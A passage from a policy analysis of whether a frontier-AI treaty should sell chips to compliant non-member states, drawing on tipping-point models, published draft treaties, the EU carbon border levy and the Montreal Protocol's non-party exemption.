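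Nordhaus comes closest to addressing this issue when he defends an all-or-nothing tariff. He concedes that it departs from the principle of proportionality, but says its "in or out" nature is central to making countries focus on two possible policies. Proportionate tariffs, he writes, would lead to different equilibria. He examined one graded alternative, a duty on the carbon content of imports, and found that it did little to bring countries in. Much pollution comes from producing things that are never exported, so the duty doesn't reach it. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates.

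That result counts somewhat against conditional chip access, which also replaces a choice between two options with a more graded one. But carbon duties are weak mainly because they cover so little trade. Chips are an input to almost all the activity that an AI agreement would regulate, so even a partial restriction could matter to a buyer. Barrett calls the choice between being a party and a non-party the important binary one, but he acknowledges that there are grey areas, and a compliant outsider is in one of them.

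### The European carbon border levy

The European Union applies a conduct rule of this kind to imports through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges for the carbon emitted in making certain emissions-intensive goods. The mechanism's full phase began in January 2026. The levy gives credit for carbon prices paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government that introduces a carbon price keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, without having to sign a treaty. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) compares the levy to a "unilateral version" of a climate club.

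There is some evidence that the levy has changed policy abroad. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the same Brussels think tank, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became significantly more likely to announce carbon pricing after the EU previewed the levy in 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Poorer countries barely responded, probably because they lacked administrative capacity. The paper counts announcements, and most of the period came before anyone had to pay, so the figures show how governments reacted to the prospect of the levy.

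Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* also reports that the levy has encouraged governments to consider carbon pricing. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*, from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, describes a simulation in which Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan price carbon to avoid the levy, while China would do so only at a price below $20 per tonne. PIK describes the first four as joining "the climate coalition", although they only price carbon.

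Countries that fully link their carbon markets with the EU's can also win a complete exemption from the levy. Britain has its own carbon market, but in December 2025 a British permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about $23 less than a European one, so exporters credited with the British price would still have owed part of the levy. S&P Global reported that the EU's climate commissioner refused Britain an early waiver but said an exemption was likely once the markets were fully linked. UK in a Changing Europe (2025), a British research network, had foreseen that the EU might refuse for fear that other countries would ask for the same treatment.

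The UK and EU finished negotiating the link between their carbon markets in November 2026 and aim to start it in January 2028. The link could spare about £6.5 billion of British exports from the EU's levy, according to Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026). Each side's own law sets the conditions for exemption, so the link would not bring it automatically, according to EconoTimes' *EU-UK Carbon Market Link Would Not Automatically Waive Border Charges* (2026). Under HM Revenue & Customs' *Draft legislation* (2026), Britain would in turn exempt goods from the EU and the countries linked to it from its own planned levy.

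Britain was in effect a compliant outsider with partial credit. The EU reserved the rest for closer partners and refused to grant it early, and Britain accepted further obligations to get it. But this is one case, and an unusual one, because Britain is a neighbour and former member that had other reasons for wanting better relations.

The levy appears to have spread carbon pricing, mostly among richer countries, and has helped to produce one new market link that has yet to start. It has not brought new members into the EU, and could hardly have done so, because most of the affected countries can't join. For the same reason, we can't tell from the levy whether a conduct rule draws states away from a treaty they would otherwise have joined.

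### Moving the tipping point

An example with invented numbers can show how that might happen. Suppose there are 20 identical states. A state that stays out loses 2 for every member that refuses to trade with it, and a state that joins loses 10. If states join when the two losses are equal, a state will stay out when there are four members, because it would lose only 8, and join when there are five.

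If the members give compliant outsiders 80 percent of a member's access, the loss from staying out falls to 0.4 per member. The outsider terms cost 6, and membership costs 4 more. A compliant outsider will join only if doing so saves it at least 4 in lost access, so the tipping point rises from five members to ten.

However, states now accept safeguards once there are four members, whereas previously they would have done nothing until there were five. With four members, a state loses 8 if it refuses everything, but 6 plus 1.6, or 7.6, if it complies from outside.

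Whether the exception helps depends on how many founders there are. In this table, the founders are members regardless of what other states do, and the other states respond to them.

| Founders | No outsider status | Outsiders get 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 members, 17 refuse | 3 members, 17 refuse |
| 4 | 4 members, 16 refuse | 4 members, 16 compliant outsiders |
| 6 | 20 members | 6 members, 14 compliant outsiders |
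| 10 | 20 members | 20 members |

With four founders, the exception puts 16 more states under safeguards without reducing membership, but with six it stops a cascade that would have brought in every state. Negotiators who expect a small founding group therefore have more reason to offer conditional access than those whose group is already close to the tipping point.

The tipping point is the extra cost of membership divided by the access that a compliant outsider loses per member, here 4 divided by 0.4, or 10 members. If outsiders got 90 percent access, it would rise to 20, but each state has only 19 others. If they got full access, no number of members would be enough to make joining worthwhile.

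The members could get the tipping point back to five by leaving outsiders' access at 80 percent and adding a benefit worth 2 reserved for members. The extra burden of membership would fall to 2, so states would join once there were five members, and they would still accept safeguards once there were four. Cutting outsiders' access to 60 percent would also return the tipping point to five, but no state would then accept safeguards any earlier than it would have joined, so the exception would achieve nothing.

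A minimum-participation clause is another remedy. If the treaty takes effect only when 11 states have ratified it, each has ten fellow members from the first day and no reason to switch to outsider status. The drawback is a longer wait before the treaty binds anyone.

Real states differ in how much they would lose by joining, so exempting one can keep others out. Suppose there are two founders and four other states, which would lose 4, 6, 8 and 10 by joining. With no exemption, the two founders impose a loss of 4 on states that stay out, so the first state joins. That raises the loss to 6 and brings in the second, and so on until all six are members. If the founders instead give the first state full access to chips on undemanding outsider terms, it stays out. The other three still face a loss of only 4, so none of them joins, and the agreement has two members instead of six. The exempted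 state could still add to the pressure on others to accept safeguards if its terms forbid it to resell chips to states that refuse those safeguards, but it adds nothing to the pressure to join.

A constant loss of 2 per member describes general trade better than it describes chips. A few countries supply nearly all AI chips, so an outsider loses most of its access when those countries join and almost none when a country that only buys chips joins. Hovi and colleagues also point out that exclusive technology, unlike market access, probably becomes less valuable as more states get it, because the competitive edge shrinks. A cascade driven by chips alone would therefore probably happen early or not at all. Once the suppliers have joined, a compliant outsider's decision depends mostly on the obligation gap, because further members barely change what it loses by staying out.

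## Which treaty duties chip conditions cover and which they miss

The example so far used an invented number for the obligation gap. The gap's real size would depend on what a treaty requires of its members and what chip sellers require of outsiders. Several published drafts are detailed enough to compare the two, though they differ on which outsiders, if any, should be able to buy chips.

### Membership or conduct

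The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest to a pure membership rule. Parties trade advanced chips freely among themselves but need authorisation to sell any to outsiders, including the processors in phones and laptops. A state that stays out therefore risks losing access to chips for everyday devices as well as for AI data centres.

Renting computing power in a member state may be the least burdensome form of chip access for an outsider, because the host country undergoes the inspections and the outsider's government signs nothing. Scher and colleagues add that parties could even cut outsiders off from finished AI models.

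Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, seems to make chip sales depend on a state's conduct in one place and on its participation in another. These conditions mostly agree if participation means taking part in the international AI agency, which sets and checks the safeguards, rather than in the agreement among exporters, and Belfield describes it that way at one point. A state could then accept the agency's safeguards, stay out of the exporters' agreement and still buy chips. It would escape few duties by staying out. Members regulate their leading AI developers, follow the safeguards, track their chips and refuse to supply states that don't meet the conditions for buying them. Only the refusal to supply clearly goes beyond what a compliant outsider would do anyway, and sellers could impose part of that duty by forbidding resale.

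*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes making access depend on conduct. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies, against minimum safety standards. Participating states could refuse to sell chips to uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to import goods made with their AI. For trade purposes, they would treat a certified state as a participant.

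In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk AI from non-members. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. Once in, a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its hardware supply. Non-members could get high-risk models only under conditions that the members set together, but O'Keefe does not specify those conditions.

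*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* combines the two tests. It proposes that a coalition of middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race, restrict exports of AI hardware and software, as well as imports of AI services from non-members. Heavier penalties, up to complete economic isolation, would depend on how dangerous a country's AI research was. A cautious outsider would avoid those penalties but still face the trade restrictions. The agreement would start once its signatories had 20 percent of both world GDP and world population, which they could reach without the United States or China.

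*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, from July 2026, would solve the problem of outsiders by getting them to sign. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed and expects them to press other countries to join, so every state able to host frontier development would probably sign.

The drafts whose chip conditions test conduct tend to require little else of members, so a compliant outsider in Belfield's or Trager's scheme would have almost the same duties as a member. The MIRI draft requires far more of its parties, so the gap between an outsider's duties and a member's is much wider.

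### Duties that fit into a chip sale

A seller can put any condition in a chip contract, but a condition works best when losing the chips would stop the forbidden activity, or at least make it much harder. This table applies that test to the main duties in the MIRI draft.

| Duty of a party | Can a chip sale carry it? |
|---|---|
| Keep training runs below 10²⁴ operations and get approval above 10²² | Yes |
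| Keep clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities | Yes, if the terms cover all the buyer's chips |
| Admit inspectors | Yes at data centres, less easily elsewhere |
| Get approval before passing chips on | Yes |
| Pay dues | Yes |
| Prevent banned research | Poorly |
| Support action against violators | Trade measures only |
| Accept later amendments | Only while the buyer wants more chips |
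| Give 12 months' notice of withdrawal | Partly |

Chip conditions cover the treaty's training limits best. Parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of older models above 10²³. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. An outsider can accept these rules for its data centre as easily as a party can. Engineers can also build part of the limit into the equipment by connecting the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so the data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones.

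The duty to monitor facilities applies to every cluster above the size limit, wherever its chips came from. Parties must declare these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. A sales contract that covered only new chips would miss clusters built from chips the buyer already had. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. A government that already had 1,000 H100s in an undeclared building could break the training limit there while its new data centre passed every inspection. Sellers can close this gap by requiring the buyer to declare all its clusters before it gets any more chips.

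Sellers can also easily attach re-export controls to a sale. A party must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, even within its own borders, and must wait for approval. A seller can demand the same of an outsider and stop deliveries if chips go missing. This works less well for an outsider that makes its own chips and so doesn't depend on the sellers. To control what Taiwan exports, for instance, members would need leverage over something its factories have to import, such as the Dutch machines that print circuit patterns, which the draft restricts more strictly than chips.

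Chip conditions can naturally cover routine inspections of the data centre. But the draft also allows challenge inspections of places where members suspect hidden activity. The two founding powers must both approve each one, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and a party may face up to 20 a year. The suspected site might not contain any imported chips. An outsider that agreed to such inspections would be opening its territory to inspectors, which is a much larger concession than giving them access to a building full of imported chips.

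Dues are the easiest treaty duty to copy in chip conditions. In the MIRI draft, only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay for the organisation, so staying out saves other countries nothing in dues. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI text, requires every party to pay on a scale based on the United Nations' scale. Sellers could collect a similar contribution from outsiders by adding a surcharge to chip orders. A 1% surcharge on 50,000 H100s would raise about $16 million at 2025 prices.

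### Duties that reach beyond the chips

Parties to the MIRI draft must prevent research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They must also prevent work on better AI chips and on training methods that would let developers avoid monitored facilities. The strictest category is banned research, which a party may not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

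The draft restricts research because better methods weaken every limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

Enforcing the research rules requires monitoring people. Each party sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and penalises violations. Officials from the United States and China may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This supervision does not depend on where a country's chips are, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats protecting algorithms and training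 data as a separate task from controlling chips.

A condition on what chips may run could forbid research done by AI systems, since those systems run on chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. AI has since taken over a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a chip condition could now cover more of it. But inspectors would have to distinguish banned research from everything else a trained model does, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a training run. The condition would also still miss human researchers with a small cluster.

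Each party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop others from building a superintelligence, so it can meet its duty to support action against violators without taking part. These measures start with sanctions and could, as a last resort, include sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Parties also promise not to treat proportionate action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, says a key way to think about the agreement is as a defensive military coalition.

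Chip terms could cover the economic part of this duty. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, states should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Certified states would then punish a violator without having to organise first. They would have to act together to avoid punishing it, because any state that stopped on its own would risk losing its certificate. Sellers could likewise require a compliant outsider to refuse chips to states that reject safeguards. A government seems much less likely to promise, as part of a chip purchase, to tolerate an air strike on its ally. If the strike came, it might well value the alliance more than its next chip delivery.

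Future rules are also difficult to attach to a sale because, even if the seller's contract binds an outsider to the treaty's rules "as amended", the outsider can reject a new rule and give up further deliveries. Under the MIRI draft, a party that rejects a new rule must either break the treaty or leave it. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the Executive Council agrees, and other parties can recommend changes but can't block them. The head of the technical body can also tighten training limits or research rules immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the Council must approve the changes.

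These rules affect F, which in the model of the joining decision is the value a government puts on staying free of future obligations. F should be large under the MIRI draft, at least for a country that distrusts Washington or Beijing, because those two governments can rewrite its duties. F would be smaller under *A Tentative Draft*, where any party can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it, although a majority of a 15-member council can still change the technical limits. Negotiators could therefore make joining more attractive without changing the chip terms, by giving ordinary members more control over their future obligations. The drawback is that a treaty about a fast-moving technology would be slower to change.

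The treaty is also hard to leave. A party may withdraw only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A sales contract could require notice and the return of the chips it covers, though chips that keep working after permission ends are a separate problem. Making the buyer give up factories and chips it had built for itself would be much harder.

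### A state that keeps every chip condition

Suppose the government from the first example gets its 50,000 chips as a compliant outsider. It declares every large cluster, admits inspectors, resells no chips and keeps all training within the limits, but it has promised nothing about research.

A university group in the country studies how to train language models with less computing. It owns 16 H100s, the most it can have without monitoring. Each experiment takes about a week and stays below 10²² operations, so it needs no approval. Over two years, the group finds two methods that each cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds, and it publishes both online.

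Together, the methods cut the computation needed for training to a ninth. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the treaty's limit. Using the new methods, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, less than half the limit. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could finish the training in under 11 months instead of eight years.

The outsider's own data centre might never use the methods. If its terms include the approved list of techniques, inspectors would refuse any run above 10²² operations that used the methods. But developers everywhere can read the papers describing them, including developers in states that have accepted no safeguards.

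Members could restore the earlier level of protection by tightening their own limits ninefold. The training ceiling would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, and the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. Members would therefore face stricter limits and a much harder search because of work in a country that had kept all its commitments.

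The sellers could stop delivering chips, and the treaty might require them to, because it forbids parties to provide chips for banned research. They could not knowingly supply the group's experiments. But if the group had bought its 16 chips years earlier, sales to the national data centre would not be supporting the research, and the prohibition might not apply. Even if the sellers stopped deliveries, the papers would still be online.

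If the state were a party, its government would have had to forbid the project and penalise anyone who carried it out. Researchers might still have broken the law, but the government would have been responsible for trying to stop them. Other parties could also have demanded an explanation within days, which an outsider's government does not owe them.

The chip conditions would still slow this kind of research. Methods that work in small experiments often work less well in large models, and the group can't test its ideas at full scale in an inspected data centre. The example probably overstates what a small group could achieve, because two threefold improvements in two years would match the historical trend, which came from researchers who could run large tests. A country with many such groups might come closer to that rate.

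### Copying every duty into the outsider terms

The sellers could also make chip access depend on the research ban and every other duty in the treaty. The fear of losing chips might prevent a banned publication, even though cutting off the chips afterward would not undo it. A government that needed new chips every few years would have a strong reason to make its universities obey the ban.

This reply is partly right, because a seller can punish behaviour that has nothing to do with chips by withholding the next delivery, provided the buyer values it enough. The middle-power proposal applies the same idea more broadly, punishing dangerous research with sanctions that can eventually cover the whole economy.

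Every duty added to the outsider terms makes them less attractive to the states they were meant to recruit. In the earlier example, full chip access led both State 1 and State 2 to comply from outside, where they avoided membership duties that would have left them worse off by another 15 and 60, respectively. If the outsider terms copy all of those duties, complying from outside is worth 45 to State 1 and −25 to State 2. State 1 then joins, because joining is worth 50, and State 2 neither joins nor complies, because refusing is worth 5. The outcome is the same as if members had sold chips only to one another.

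Adding a fixed share of the extra burden to the outsider terms doesn't help here, because no single share works for both states. State 1 joins only if the outsider terms include more than two-thirds of the extra burden, while State 2 accepts those terms only if they include less than half.

But which duties the sellers copy into the chip conditions can matter more than how much they copy. Suppose the research ban accounts for 3 of State 1's 15 and 50 of State 2's 60, because State 2 has a large AI industry. The sellers could then copy every duty except that ban.

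| Duties in the outsider terms | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip duties only | Complies from outside | Complies from outside |
| Every duty | Joins | Refuses both |
| Every duty except the research ban | Joins | Complies from outside |

In the last row, complying from outside is worth 48 to State 1 and 25 to State 2. Terms like these give outsiders full chip access and still bring State 1 into the treaty. But they exempt State 2 from the research ban because it does so much of the research. Whether the terms are worth accepting depends on how much of the danger comes from State 2's data centres and how much from its researchers' ideas.

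If the terms did copy every duty, complying and joining would look very similar on the day of signature. At full chip access, a state would then join only if the reserved benefits were worth more to it than the freedom it kept as an outsider (R > F in the notation used earlier). That freedom is mainly the ability to refuse new rules and to leave more easily. A party that no longer wants chips still has to meet its duties until it completes the year-long withdrawal. An outsider's duties last only as long as it wants what the sellers offer, so a country that built its own chip industry could stop importing chips and stop observing the research ban.

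Taiwan has little prospect of ordinary membership, so copying the treaty's duties into its chip conditions would be close to the best available arrangement. If the special status that Scher and colleagues propose for Taiwan included the research ban, it would have almost the same obligations as a member. A government that could join but didn't want to would have less reason to accept such terms, because they would impose nearly all the duties it had stayed out to avoid.

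## What happened when the Montreal Protocol exempted compliant non-parties

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, banned its parties from trading those chemicals with non-parties. The parties could exempt a non-party that followed the treaty's rules, which meant taking on nearly every duty of membership. Every country eventually joined, so the exemption clearly didn't ruin the treaty. It is harder to tell whether the exemption changed any country's decision to join, because few states used it and the treaty also offered members money and time to comply.

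### The ban and the exemption

The main chemicals the Protocol controlled were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and the cleaning of electronics, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Parties had to cut production and consumption on a schedule, which later meetings tightened to require cuts to zero. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1997 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the ban on trade with non-parties. Parties stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. Most also had to refuse refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products from non-parties if these contained the chemicals. A state outside the treaty would therefore lose its foreign supply at once, while members gave up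 the chemicals in stages.

The parties could exempt a non-party only if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls and had sent data to prove it. In November 1992 they offered a provisional exemption, set out in ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992). A non-party could go on receiving exports until the next year's meeting if it declared its compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. It had to observe the trade ban as well as the phase-out, which meant refusing to trade with outsiders that didn't comply.

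### The 22 cases

By 1996 the treaty's Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance, had considered data from 22 states and accepted 13, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. The committee's own record of its August 1993 meeting, UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993), names all 22. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, and one of the 22 "states" was Hong Kong, then a British territory.)

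| | Data accepted | More data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Protocol | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname |
| Outside only the London Amendment | Belgium, Hong Kong, Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | Malta |

Only four of the 13 states in Victor's figure were outside the Protocol. The other nine already belonged to it but had not yet ratified the London Amendment of 1990, which added more chemicals. The treaty treats a member that hasn't ratified an amendment as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment covers. In a separate decision in 1992, the parties exempted a fifth outsider, Colombia, according to InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties. The exemption ran from January 1993 until the Protocol took effect for Colombia, so the parties evidently expected it to join.

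The committee did not explain its decisions on individual states, but the data submissions suggest that it mattered whether a state had declared that it observed the trade ban on other non-parties. According to the summary in UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), all four accepted outsiders had made this declaration, and none of the eight others had said whether they observed the ban. The quality of the figures seems to have mattered less. The committee wanted more information from Laos, which had supplied consumption data for 1986, 1989 and 1992, but was satisfied with Myanmar's submission, which covered only 1992.

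The provisional exemption lasted less than eight months. In November 1993 the parties applied the ban to all non-parties again, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). They extended the exemption only for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, four members that had asked for time to finish ratifying the London Amendment. By October 1994 only Poland and Turkey still had the exemption, and ECOLEX's *Decision VI/4* (1994) records that both intended to ratify in 1995.

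All the exempted non-parties later became parties. According to the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, Myanmar acceded on 24 November 1993, five days after the meeting closed, and Viet Nam on 26 January 1994. Lithuania was a party by December 1995, when the committee was pressing it to accept the London Amendment as well. Guyana and Colombia joined by 16 September 2009 at the latest, the date *Treaties and Decisions* gives for the Protocol's universal ratification.

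All four exempted states later joined, but so did the eight outsiders whose data fell short, and everyone else. We therefore can't infer much from that record about the effect of exemptions. Laos, which never satisfied the committee, acceded only in August 1998, more than four years after Viet Nam. If exemptions kept states out, we would expect the opposite, but two or three dates can't settle the matter.

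These governments were also never offered a permanent exemption. They knew from the start that the exemption would be reviewed within a year, and the committee had the secretariat remind them. The exemption may simply have covered states that were already planning to join. Myanmar joined five days after the meeting, so it had almost certainly decided to do so beforehand. One non-party's delegate told the meeting that his country had finished its domestic procedures and only had to deposit the papers, and another said that his government had decided to join.

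The list of 22 also leaves out some of the fastest joiners, because UNEP counted non-parties as parties if they had sent data and then ratified before August 1993, as Solomon Islands did. Most of those left on the list used very little of the chemicals. Eleven of the 12 states outside the Protocol were developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Suriname imported about 8.6 tonnes of CFCs a year and Mali about 30, while the United States had used about 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, weighted by ozone damage. None of these cases shows how a large industrial country would have used a lasting exemption.

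Later meetings used the exemption mainly for members that were slow to ratify amendments. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions for 11 named countries, including Belgium, Kenya and Bolivia, that had not yet accepted the 1999 Beijing Amendment.

### South Korea's electronics

The OECD study treats South Korea as perhaps the most important country that the trade ban brought into the treaty. According to the study, Korea could probably have become self-sufficient in the chemicals. Its factories made 36 percent of what it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990. Early estimates also put the cost of switching to substitutes far above any help Korea could expect from the treaty.

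But Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the electronics industry used CFCs as solvents. The treaty required parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none. A ban would have threatened Korea's sales to the United States and Europe, its main markets. Korea joined the treaty in 1992.

The parties never imposed that ban, deciding in November 1993 that it was not feasible. An expert panel had found that CFC solvents left no detectable trace in finished electronics, and that for other goods the cost of testing would far exceed the benefit to the ozone layer. So the threat that seems to have influenced Korea was unenforceable for its most important export. Chip sellers have a more credible threat because they can stop deliveries.

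The OECD study describes the restrictions as a penalty for staying outside the treaty, but adds that they were, "more accurately", a penalty for not complying. Korea could have adopted the treaty's controls, asked for an exemption and protected its exports without joining. The threat to its electronics exports is therefore a good explanation for why Korea would give up CFCs, but not for why it also joined.

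The OECD study lists several other factors that each contributed to particular countries' decisions to join, including public concern about the ozone layer, financial and technical help, a ten-year grace period for developing countries, and announcements by multinational companies that they would replace the chemicals. But the grace period and the money may have mattered little to Korea. The treaty reserved them for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, and in November 1993 the parties classed Korea as above that limit, subject to any new data.

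A change in how the treaty counted exports gave exporters a reason to prefer customers that had joined. The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 abroad, its consumption was 80 tonnes when the buyer was a party and 100 when it wasn't. A country with a limit of 80 tonnes would therefore break the treaty by selling to a non-party. The 1992 decision lifted the export ban for compliant non-parties but didn't mention this counting rule, so exporters may still have preferred to sell to parties.

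A chip agreement could copy that rule. If members had national limits on computing power, chips sold to another member could count against the buyer's limit, while chips sold to a compliant outsider counted against the seller's. Sellers would then be reluctant to supply the outsider even though it met all its conditions.

### Why India and China waited for money

India and China had nearly 40 percent of the world's people and used only small amounts of the chemicals, but their use was likely to grow quickly as millions more households bought refrigerators. That growth would have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere, which gave the two countries leverage. They were reluctant to accept limits on their development to solve a problem that richer countries had caused, and both made clear that they would join only if the treaty came with adequate financial help.

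In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing-country members' extra costs of following the treaty. Richer members contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, and the parties added $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. The budget rose to $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. Developing countries also got half of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects, where a proposal put to a vote needs two-thirds of each group to pass. A developing country that joined could therefore receive money from the fund and have some say in how it was spent.

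According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting, even though the treaty already had its trade ban and grace period. Participation rose rapidly afterwards. The OECD considers the Fund critical to bringing in India and China. Once they had joined, it says, the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for practically every other country. This fits the tipping models described earlier.

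This sequence is the best evidence in the ozone record that benefits reserved for members can succeed where a trade threat has not, but it is less clear-cut than the study suggests. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had all joined by the end of August 1989, before there was any fund, according to dates from the NUS Centre for International Law. All three had growing export industries, so the trade threat may have been enough to persuade them. The import ban also started only in January 1990, a few months before the London meeting, so some of the later accessions may have been a delayed response to it. According to the OECD study itself, nobody can separate the effects of the trade ban and the money.

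Gabon and the Dominican Republic, two of the non-parties that submitted data, both asked for technical and financial help in phasing out the chemicals. An exemption could have secured their supplies, but only membership would have made them eligible for the Multilateral Fund.

Reserved money also gave the parties some influence over states that had already joined. According to Victor, Mauritania repeatedly failed to report its baseline data. In 1995 the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled Mauritania to money from the Fund, and the data arrived within days. Lithuania was not eligible for the Fund, but the committee told it that international lenders would not finance its ozone projects unless it ratified the London Amendment.

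### Why staying out gained so little

To qualify for the Protocol's exemption, an outsider had to meet almost all of the important obligations of membership. It had to cut production and consumption, report its figures and refuse to trade with states that didn't comply. In the notation used earlier, the obligation gap (Cm − Co) was therefore close to zero. F, the value of avoiding future rules, was also low, because an outsider had to show each year that it still complied. Poland and Turkey, for example, had to send new data to keep their exemption for 1995–96.

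For a developing country, complying from outside could have been harder than joining. The exemption required compliance with the treaty's main schedule, and only parties could claim the grace period. Under the deadlines set in 1992, an outsider following the main schedule would have had to give up CFCs by the end of 1995, while a poor member had until 2010. The committee may have been more lenient in practice, since it accepted Viet Nam, which had declared only that it observed the trade ban. But a poor country relying on the exemption would still have given up its claim to the Fund.

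Members used the extra time to consume more. Between 1986 and 1994, China's annual consumption of CFCs and halons rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes and India's from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes, all within the rules. If the parties had applied the exemption as written, neither country could have done this as a compliant outsider.

A rich country had slightly more to gain by staying out, because it would not have had to pay into the Fund. None of the 12 outsiders was rich, so the record doesn't show whether that saving would have tempted one to stay out.

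### Why chips are different

Access to CFCs gave countries little reason to stay outside the treaty, because buyers would soon have to do without them. A rich outsider exempted in 1993 could have lawfully bought them for less than three more years. By then developed countries had cut their production and consumption of CFCs and halons by about 70 percent, and substitutes were proving cheaper than expected. Demand for AI chips, by contrast, is growing, and a government that buys them will want replacements every few years, so lasting access without membership would be worth much more to it than a few more years of CFCs.

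As demand for chips grows, outsiders have more to lose by breaking the terms of conditional access, so those terms become better at keeping them under safeguards. But growing demand gives them no more reason to join if they already get the same chips as members. The ozone treaty could give compliant outsiders full access because members received other benefits. The Multilateral Fund probably did the most to bring in India and China, and a chip agreement that copied the exemption without a similar fund would lack that incentive.

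A state that complies without joining could also do more harm to an AI agreement than to the ozone treaty. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so an outsider that phased them out protected the ozone layer about as well as a member did. Companies couldn't move the banned activity to a compliant outsider, because the outsider had to ban it too. The OECD study found very few cases of companies moving production of the chemicals abroad to escape the controls, though it attributes much of this to wide membership. An outsider to the MIRI draft, however, could obey every rule about its chips and still host research that weakens the limits for everyone.

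The Montreal record supports exempting compliant outsiders when the exemption's terms cover nearly all the danger and the treaty also rewards its members generously. It is much weaker evidence for an exemption whose terms cover only chips when the treaty also restricts research.

### CITES and papers from non-parties

Members of CITES, the endangered-species convention, can accept a non-party's documents in place of the convention's own permits. This check covers a single shipment, whereas the Montreal exemption depends on a country's whole record. A non-party could issue acceptable documents for one shipment without adopting the convention's controls on the rest of its trade.

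This let the wildlife traders mentioned earlier pass forbidden shipments through non-parties. Once CITES members began checking who had issued the papers, they could more easily spot false or worthless ones, but non-parties could still trade without joining.

If a chip agreement approved outsiders one order at a time, a buyer in an approved country could likewise pass chips to a country that refuses safeguards. The Montreal rule addressed this by making compliant outsiders apply the trade ban themselves. Even so, the OECD study reports that illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was about 20,000 tonnes a year by 1997, though it doesn't trace this trade to exempted outsiders. Rich members had banned most new CFCs, while poorer members could still buy them. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal everywhere, so smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled.

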